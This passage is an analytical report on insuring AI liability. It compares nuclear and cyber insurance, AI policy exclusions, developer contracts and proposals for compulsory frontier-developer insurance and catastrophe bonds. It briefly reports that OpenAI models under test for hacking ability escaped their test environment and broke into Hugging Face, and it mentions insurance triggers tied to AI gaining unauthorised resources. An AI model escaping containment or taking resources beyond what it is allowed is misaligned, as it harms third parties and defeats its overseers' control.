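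The dismissal of the executives shows how private supervision can work. INPO understood the problem, had access to the company's board and could alert a regulator with the power to shut the plant. We can't tell from this case how many accidents INPO prevented, or whether the board would have acted without the threat from the NRC. Trout lists the constant possibility of government action among the reasons the industry's self-regulation succeeded.

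The history of cyber insurance has the same limitation. It explains how competition and legal secrecy kept insurers from learning about security, but not how many attacks would have happened without insurance. Comparing the two industries does not solve this problem because they differ in too many ways. Nuclear insurers have a few dozen sites to inspect, no competitors and a powerful federal regulator working alongside them. Most of the dangers they study also come from equipment and human error rather than from criminals who adapt.

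### Why critics call the liability cap a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its limit on liability is a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for all the damage. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and victims would have to rely on Congress for the other $42 billion or so.

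The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is, which nobody knows precisely. Suppose an accident at a single reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion more than the limit. If the chance of this were 1 in 100,000 a year, insuring the excess at a fair price would cost about $740,000 a year per reactor. If it were 1 in 10,000, the cost would be about $7.4 million, nearly seven times the average premium that a site with one reactor pays for its first $500 million of cover. Insurers would charge more than either figure because the risk is so uncertain.

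The government supports reactors smaller than 100 megawatts more directly. Their owners need at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government pays for any further damage up to a total of $560 million.

Supporters of the Act reply that victims might otherwise wait years for compensation or get little from a bankrupt company. After Three Mile Island, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. Congress has extended the system to the end of 2065.

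The liability cap may have less effect on how carefully owners run their reactors than its critics fear. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap well above a company's assets does little to weaken its incentive to take care. On this view, the subsidy from the cap mainly makes nuclear power cheaper and so encourages companies to build more reactors.

That argument is about individual owners, but the system also relies on owners and insurers to supervise one another. The insurance pool pays at most $500 million per accident, and the other owners pay nothing towards damage above $16.3 billion. A safety measure that cut the damage from a single-reactor accident from $90 billion to $40 billion would therefore not reduce the liability payments of the pool or the other owners.

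## How AI liability is insured today

A business whose AI harms someone will usually turn first to the liability insurance it already has. General liability policies cover a company when it injures or defames someone or damages property, and professional liability policies cover mistakes in services such as accounting or design. Insurers wrote most of these policies before generative AI, which produces text, images and code, came into wide use. They can keep covering it under the old policies, exclude it, or sell separate policies for it.

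### Policies that do not mention AI

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies neither include nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure them. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries and has no clause about AI, so the insurer will probably pay. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says today's broad policies generally cover AI, but Rosanes reports a warning that unclear wording could lead to disputes.

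Under silent cover, testing the chatbot does not lower the shop's premium, because the premium does not depend on the chatbot. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model AI risks or include them in their prices. Many insurers do not know which customers use AI. In the earlier formula, *a* is zero for this risk, so the insurance only weakens the shop's motive to take care.

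In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) was in silent policies, whose premiums did not account for that risk. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were co-authors, but AIUC sells AI insurance and gains customers if businesses doubt their existing policies.

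### Clauses that exclude AI

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's descriptions of three such clauses.

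| ISO form | Harm it excludes if generative AI was involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | The chatbot's advice injures a customer |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely calls someone a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work | A machine designed with AI injures its user |

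Some insurers have written broader clauses of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a client sues an architect over a leaking roof and wrongly alleges that the architect used AI to check the drawings. The insurer could cite the exclusion even though no AI was involved. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

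Insurers generally need approval from state regulators to use new wording in standard policies. More than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI in 2026, according to CSIS. Companies seeking exclusions include Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

These figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer can get approval and never use the clause. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings probably mean insurers will adopt the clauses soon. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies,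 and that most businesses had not checked whether their policies had one.

A widely cited table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, makes cover look scarcer than it was. In October 2025 the association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance, and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. But a business needs only one policy that pays for each kind of harm. General and product liability policies still covered injuries and property damage, cyber policies covered privacy breaches, and employment policies covered discrimination by AI hiring tools. The table is out of date on injuries and property damage, which two of the ISO forms now exclude.

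Insurers can also limit cover for AI without excluding it. A $10 million cyber policy might pay no more than $500,000 for losses involving AI. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Some existing cyber policies may not cover agents anyway, because they refer to the actions of a "user", a term that could include only employees and contractors.

Exclusions could make some businesses more careful. If a shop's insurer excludes AI, the shop has to pay a customer injured by its chatbot itself, so it has a stronger reason to test the chatbot than it did when its policy covered AI without mentioning it. The effect is weaker if the shop doesn't have enough money to pay, and the customer may then go without compensation.

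CSIS is more concerned that businesses will stop using AI if they cannot insure it. That would be a change in activity, like leaving a flood plain, and would reduce harm from AI without making the systems still in use any safer. CSIS thinks AI exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals, so this effect is still a forecast.

### Specialist AI policies

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The table is based on CSIS's survey of the market, and every company listed has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

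| Seller | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Since 2018, cover that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla AI | Cover for poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations |
| Testudo | Since January 2026, cover for lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI |
| AIUC | AI cover for companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices |
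| AXA XL | Since October 2024, an addition to cyber policies that covers tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| CFC | Since June 2026, explicit AI cover in seven of its existing kinds of policy |

Armilla will cover a single customer for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. These limits are probably enough for a shop with a chatbot, but not for a company whose model is used by thousands of other businesses. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has tested a policy for claims that AI output infringed someone's intellectual property, used their likeness or damaged their reputation.

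The terms of AI policies differ in how closely they depend on safety. Under Munich Re's policy, the insurer and the customer first agree on a measure of accuracy or error. For example, if they agree that a tool for screening mortgage applications should be right 95 percent of the time, Munich Re pays when the tool's accuracy falls to 90 percent. Munich Re has evaluated one mortgage tool that it insures. An insurer that can measure errors directly can base premiums on them, much as Michigan's insurers could base premiums on the age of a fuel tank. But a tool can be accurate on average and still cause serious harm in rare cases, so the policy is closer to a performance guarantee than to insurance against accidents.

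Beazley, another insurer, requires applicants to answer structured questions about how they govern their use of AI before it will provide cover. CSIS does not describe how Beazley checks the answers. Cyber insurers also relied on questionnaires and learned little from them about their customers' security.

AXA XL avoids part of the problem by covering only companies that develop or run their own generative models, so a company that just uses ChatGPT doesn't qualify. CSIS explains that an insurer can examine the training data and testing of a model its customer controls, but not those of a model the customer rents. Most businesses that want AI insurance rent their models.

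It is unclear how much a good test result or audit reduces the price of any of these policies. Munich Re presumably charges more to insure a tool that makes more mistakes, but CSIS gives no premiums, and without them nobody outside the insurers can calculate a discount. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent extra for generative AI cover. That suggests strong demand but doesn't show whether safer companies would pay less.

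### How contracts divide the risk

Most specialist policies are for companies that use AI, which need them partly because developers accept so little liability in their contracts. OpenAI's standard terms for businesses limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a fault in the model, it could recover at most 4 percent of its loss from OpenAI. CSIS says Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms.

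Copyright and other intellectual property claims are the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against them. These promises can be expensive, and Anthropic's October 2026 share-offering documents disclose indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The promises do not cover deaths, injuries, discrimination, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks.

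These contracts weaken any effect that users' insurance might have on developers. If a developer fixes a fault and prevents $5 million of losses, most of the saving goes to its customers and their insurers. Insurers could push developers to compete on safety by charging less to companies that choose safer models. But companies have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and even large businesses report accepting terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers.

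A contract cannot limit a developer's liability to people or companies that did not agree to it. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering such an event. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models did and for $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its account. This kind of harm is closest to what compulsory insurance for frontier developers would be meant to cover.

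### What frontier developers carry

People familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy told the Financial Times in October 2025 that it provides up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but another person familiar with it put the figure much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that OpenAI used, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to risk) for AI model providers. By comparison, large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for well-understood risks such as property damage.

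Insurers are reluctant to cover AI liability mainly because one fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, much as a flaw in Windows could affect many of a cyber insurer's customers. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI clearly fails three tests of insurability, including the one on the size of the largest possible loss.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also says that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns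 Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. The warning suggests that a leading developer isn't counting on its insurance to pay for a catastrophe. It isn't an estimate of how likely one is, since companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by shareholders.

The filing also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders. This is weak evidence that insurers are basing prices on safety, because companies usually pay more for this cover when they sell shares to the public and gain many more shareholders who might sue.

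### Paying from their own funds

Developers pay for most of their risk themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Not all of this would be available to victims, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

Developers have so much cash and so little insurance that the premium hardly affects their motive to take care. The table compares two safety measures for a developer with OpenAI's reported cover and Anthropic's cash. The first cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, and the second cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Each prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. The table assumes that courts would hold the developer fully liable,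 that the insurer prices the risk perfectly, and that the developer has no assets besides its cash.

| Who gains from the measure each year | $10 billion accident | $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through a lower premium | $3 million | $30,000 |
| Developer, by avoiding uninsured losses | $97 million | $13.1 million |
| Everyone else | $0 | $86.9 million |

The developer can pay for all the harm from the smaller accident, so it already has the full financial motive to prevent it, and insurance adds nothing to that motive. In the catastrophe, the developer is judgment-proof and bears only about 13 percent of the harm. Theory predicts that insurance would help most in this case, but the $300 million policy covers only 0.03 percent of the loss.

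OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the developer. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and online-platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can set aside money for future claims, which helps victims if the developer later runs short of money. But it cannot give the developer a meaningful discount for safety, because the premium goes from the parent company to its own subsidiary. If the captive buys reinsurance, the outside reinsurer has a reason to check the developer's safety, though only for the share of the risk it takes on.

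### Policy limits beside known claims

The next table sets the reported policy limits beside some of the best-known losses and claims involving AI companies or their products.

| Policy limit or claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's loss over false information from its chatbot | 812 Canadian dollars |
| Armilla's limit for one customer | $25 million |
| Loss at the engineering firm Arup after fraudsters imitated its executives with AI | $25 million |
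| AIUC's limit for one customer | $50 million |
| Hugging Face's request to OpenAI | $100 million in computing |
| Defamation claim against Google over AI search summaries | $110 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

A federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in July 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). The settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover and 30 times AIUC's limit. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own funds, but Sellers says only that insurance did not pay the full amount, so an insurer may have paid part. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was slightly more than 1 percent of the cash it had in October.

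The amounts are not all comparable. Google and OpenAI may pay much less than claimants have asked for, or nothing. Arup was the victim of a crime, and a company normally needs separate crime insurance to cover stolen money. The Anthropic case shows how large a claim against a developer can be, but it concerned copyright, so it doesn't show how much a safety failure would cost.

Copyright also features heavily in the wider record of AI incidents and lawsuits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involve companies that merely use AI. These companies may cause little harm, they may settle quietly, or the people they harm may not know that AI was involved. Whatever the reason, insurers have few claims to use when pricing cover for ordinary businesses, and almost none for pricing catastrophe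 risk.

Testudo, which sells insurance against lawsuits involving generative AI, counted nearly 11 times as many such cases in the United States by 2025 as in 2021. Even if the count is accurate, insurers can learn more from it about how often people sue than about which safety practices prevent harm.

### Whether insurance has changed any safety practice

There seems to be no public evidence that a premium or condition in an AI policy has led any company to change how it builds, tests or uses AI. Beazley's questions may have prompted some applicants to write rules for their staff, and Munich Re's evaluations may have exposed faults that customers then fixed. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has published figures on them. The market is also very young, with several products less than a year old.

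The spread of exclusions could let researchers study how businesses respond to losing AI cover. Policies renew throughout the year, and regulators had not approved every request for an exclusion, so similar businesses will lose cover at different times. Researchers could compare those that have lost it with those that have not, and record whether they test their AI more, have staff check its output or stop using it. This would be more reliable than comparing insured with uninsured companies, which would be as misleading here as for cyber insurance. Insurers would need to disclose which policies contain the exclusions. The study would show how businesses respond to bearing their own losses, but not how they respond to a discount.

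To test the effect of price, researchers would need insurers to release the prices they quoted each applicant before and after an audit, what the audit found and what the applicant then fixed, with customers' names removed. Ideally, an insurer would vary the size of the discount at random, as Mol and colleagues did in their flood games. As with cyber insurance, researchers would also need a record of incidents that does not depend on claims.

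There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study, so the most useful evidence would be documents showing that an insurer asked for a specific change, such as further tests of a model's hacking ability, and that the developer made the change without having already planned it. A delayed release would not be enough, because EconoTimes reports that Anthropic already tells investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a model if its evaluations or monitoring show that it needs more testing.

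## Proposals for compulsory AI liability insurance

Frontier developers have little insurance against catastrophes, and the market is unlikely to supply more without government action. A law could require developers to carry insurance, but its effect on safety would depend on who had to insure, against which harms, for how much and with which insurer.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, compares a mandate that would probably achieve little with one that might make developers more careful.

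| Feature | Broad mandate, which Trout rejects | Narrow mandate, which Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for harms such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
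| Insurer | Almost any, including a developer's captive | A financially strong insurer, but not a captive that covers only its parent |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for the new business by keeping prices down. They would collect data on claims but do little to assess risks in advance. Because their cover would be spread over many small policies, they would have little reason to inspect any one customer. Google and Microsoft could insure through their captives (insurance companies they own), and insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them.

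The narrow mandate requires more cover than insurers now sell. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit.

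Trout wants to use this shortage to create a specialist insurer. Developers could form a mutual, as the nuclear companies did. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk no single insurer will take. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. The pool would charge more, so the threat of it could push developers to form a mutual. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes trying the voluntary mutual first and keeping the mandate as a fallback.

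A $2 billion policy would do little about the judgment-proof problem, because a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could pay a claim of that size itself. Trout's case therefore depends more on other reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and an accident at one company would hurt them all. The company most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. A shared insurer would not be competing for market share, and it would gain from research that made every member safer. But these benefits would come mainly from its inspections, policy conditions and research, and only partly from its prices.

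Trout (2024) had earlier proposed a compulsory government programme for developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. The government, rather than insurers, would cover their disaster losses and charge each developer according to its risk.

### Insurers or auditors

Several American bills would instead license private auditors, called "independent verification organisations", to check developers' safety. Developers would usually choose and pay these auditors. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would judge safety more honestly than these auditors would.

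Weil compares the auditors to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers could shop around for a lenient agency. An auditor that a developer pays $2 million a year would keep its fee after approving a dangerous model, but might lose the client if it rejected too many models. By contrast, an insurer that has sold a $500 million policy loses an average of $5 million a year for each percentage point by which it underestimates the annual chance of a full claim.

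In Weil's design, the government would set a minimum amount of cover, though the essay gives no figure, and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess each developer's models, safety tests and release plans, and could require the developer to fix a fault as a condition of cover. Policies would last a year, but a major new training run would trigger another assessment. Insurers would also charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open.

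Weil accepts that this works only for harms an insurer could pay for. In an extreme catastrophe, the insurer would also be unable to pay the damages, so it would have no more at stake than an auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. Weil also argues that precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as stopping models from escaping their test environments, would help prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the tests that would reveal this ability might prevent few ordinary claims.

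Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires even though their own money was at stake, so insurers with a financial motive to judge safety well may still be unable to. Weil concedes that bearing the risk is not enough by itself.

Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

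These auditors will have the conflict of interest that Weil describes, but they can start within weeks, while a $2 billion insurance market does not yet exist. They can also examine dangers that no insurer would cover, whether or not a court would hold the developer liable. An insurer could use their reports too, but would have to decide how far to trust them.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

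A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance will not make developers pay for the risks they create unless the law holds them liable for the harm.

Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of expected harm a year, but courts would hold it liable for only a tenth of that. A fair premium would be $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the harm would save society $50 million a year but cut the premium by only $5 million. Even if the insurer priced its own risk correctly, the developer's saving would be only a tenth of the measure's benefit to society.

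Some current proposals would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that a model was defective. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). An Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). Liability insurance for those events would then have almost no claims to cover, so its price would barely reflect the danger.

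### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors, instead of insurers, cover extreme AI losses through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the company seeking protection pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

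For AI, each developer's coupon would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence to develop frontier models. The essay estimates the coupon with a simple formula:

Coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

The risk multiple is the extra return investors demand for taking a poorly understood risk. With an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The essay suggests the market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

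The reward for safety would be small at first. Even if a good score on the index halved a developer's coupon, the developer would save $5 million a year, while frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Investors would also have less control than an insurer, since they could not inspect a developer themselves or set new conditions each year. The bond's effect on safety would depend almost entirely on the index, which nobody has built yet.

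The conditions for payment are also hard to write. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would be quick, but the payment might not match the harm done. The bond could instead pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's accident. The essay suggests combining methods, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

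AI bonds might also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall at the same time. The essay argues that a failure to sell them would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But the failure could equally mean that investors did not trust the index or could not judge the risk.

### Allen's backstop and licensed verifiers

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS account of the AI insurance market, wants the government to make insurance easier to sell rather than compulsory. His plan begins with a national database of AI incidents. He also wants state regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and to require insurers to state whether each policy covers AI.

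Congress would also prepare a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a set amount, but would activate it only when there was enough data to design it well. Allen favours layers like those for nuclear accidents and cites a sketch from an industry report led by AIUC. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. The same report describes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. If the industry fund held $20 billion, taxpayers would cover about $79.5 billion of those losses.

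Allen wants the law to define in advance which events qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

Licensed verifiers would give insurers the information they lack. AIUC already requires certification against its own standard for AI agents as a condition of cover, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Allen suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems, which would link price to verified safety without a mandate.

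Allen also answers Weil's criticism of verifiers. The government would license them, and the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on a verifier would still risk its own money. These are real safeguards, but the share ban does not stop a verifier from wanting to keep a client. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, funded Allen's report.

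### What legislatures have done

No country appears to have a law or pending bill that requires frontier developers to buy liability insurance, though an obscure one may exist. American legislators have focused on audits, reporting and liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that goes further and would let the federal government stop a model's release. None of the measures in the table is known to require insurance.

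| Measure | What it would do or does | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Introduced in July 2026 | Weil |
| Senate draft | Create a duty of care, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Stan |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Announced in October 2026 | Wu |
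| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Licenses up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot | Signed in June 2026, starts in July 2027 | CSIS |
| California SB 813 | Shield certified developers from some lawsuits | Failed | Weil |
| Ohio HB 628 | Give verified systems a presumption against liability | In committee in August 2026 | CSIS |
| Illinois and New York laws | Require outside audits of frontier developers | Enacted | CSIS |

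Weil says Congress could add compulsory insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. The record so far suggests this would be difficult. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. In California, the governor vetoed a bill focused on developers' liability, and its sponsor later succeeded with one focused on transparency.

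In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help compensate people harmed by AI, but it formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products. Victims in Europe otherwise rely mostly on national law, so an insurer's exposure may differ between countries.

China is promoting AI insurance to speed up the use of AI. Guidelines issued in March 2026 name AI as a priority for specialised insurance policies and call for a national system of reserves to support them. CSIS does not describe any duty on developers to buy this insurance.

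### Whether insurers could price a catastrophe

Insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to base their prices on, and the technology changes faster than claims arrive. They may also be unable to test the most capable models. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raised this problem after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model.

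Weil replies that an insurer does not need to know the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses. Trout adds that testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to failure, and that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' networks continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires.

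Trout also argues that a crude price would be useful. A premium based on the size of a developer's operations would make it more expensive to release models widely, even if the insurer could not tell a careful developer from a careless one. But like Michigan's flat fee for fuel tanks, such a premium would not reward anyone for operating more safely. Trout would rely on conditions for that, such as requiring protection against hidden instructions that trick a model into misbehaving. Even so, Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks cannot effectively encourage good behaviour. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which sells such modelling.

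*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes producing some of the missing numbers with an exercise like one used in terrorism insurance. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. One scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme, so a similar exercise for AI would probably be cheap.

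The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. If a $240 billion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected annual loss is $240 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is $2.4 million. To reward safety through the premium, an insurer would also need to know how much a precaution reduces that chance. The replies show that insurers could quote a price for some catastrophic cover, but not that the price would fall by the right amount when a developer became safer.

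### Whether insurers would lobby for weak rules

Insurers can save money by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to sue. A mandate could therefore create a powerful industry with a reason to oppose stricter liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against such efforts, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s also found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence on them.

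That history involved many insurers and many kinds of policyholder, whereas a few very rich developers would own Trout's mutual. These developers already lobby on AI law and would share their insurer's interest in limiting liability.

A related danger follows from Trout's own analysis. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company's precautions against those of the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every frontier developer could therefore keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, because research that revealed a better precaution would expose any member that had not adopted it to liability. Strict liability would remove this motive, because a developer would have to pay for harm it caused regardless of how its precautions compared with its rivals'. This is one reason Trout wants strict liability alongside the insurance mandate, but an insurer owned by developers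 might oppose such a law.

### Whether a mandate would displace direct regulation

If insurers supervised developers, legislators might see less need for a public regulator, and the government might never acquire the expertise to judge AI safety itself. If the insurers then misjudged the danger, officials would depend on the industry's own account of it. Weil, however, presents it as an advantage that officials could oversee insurers without that expertise.

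Trout calls the worry well founded but argues that private and public supervision can support each other. Insurers can test standards that governments later adopt, as happened with airbags, and private bodies tend to work harder when they expect the government to step in if they fail. The nuclear industry's experience only partly supports this argument. Insurers have inspected American reactors for decades without displacing the federal regulator, but that regulator has always had the power to shut down a plant. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, although the Senate draft would create it. Passing an insurance mandate first might weaken the case for that power, so legislators who want both would be safer enacting them together.

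## What could weaken the price signal for an AI developer

Even if a law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, the premium might give them little reason to be safer, because the insurance could have flaws like those in flood insurance. A hypothetical developer illustrates how much each flaw matters. It has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm, for which courts would hold it fully liable. Its expected harm is therefore $200 million a year. A safety measure costing $60 million a year would halve the chance of that harm, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year.

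The table uses the reward formula from the flood examples and assumes that insurers charge only for expected claims. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the chance or size of an AI catastrophe.

| Developer's position | Share of the $100 million that it gains | Yearly reward |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 25% | $25 million |
| Full cover at a risk-based price | 100% | $100 million |
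| The same cover, with the government paying half the premium | 50% | $50 million |
| A $20 billion policy, with the developer liable for the rest | 35% | $35 million |
| Full cover at a price that ignores the measure | 0% | $0 |

The safety measure pays for itself only if the developer has full cover at an unsubsidised, risk-based price. Without insurance, the developer can lose at most the $50 billion it has, a quarter of the $200 billion harm. With the $20 billion policy, the developer and the insurer can together pay $70 billion, or 35 percent of the harm.

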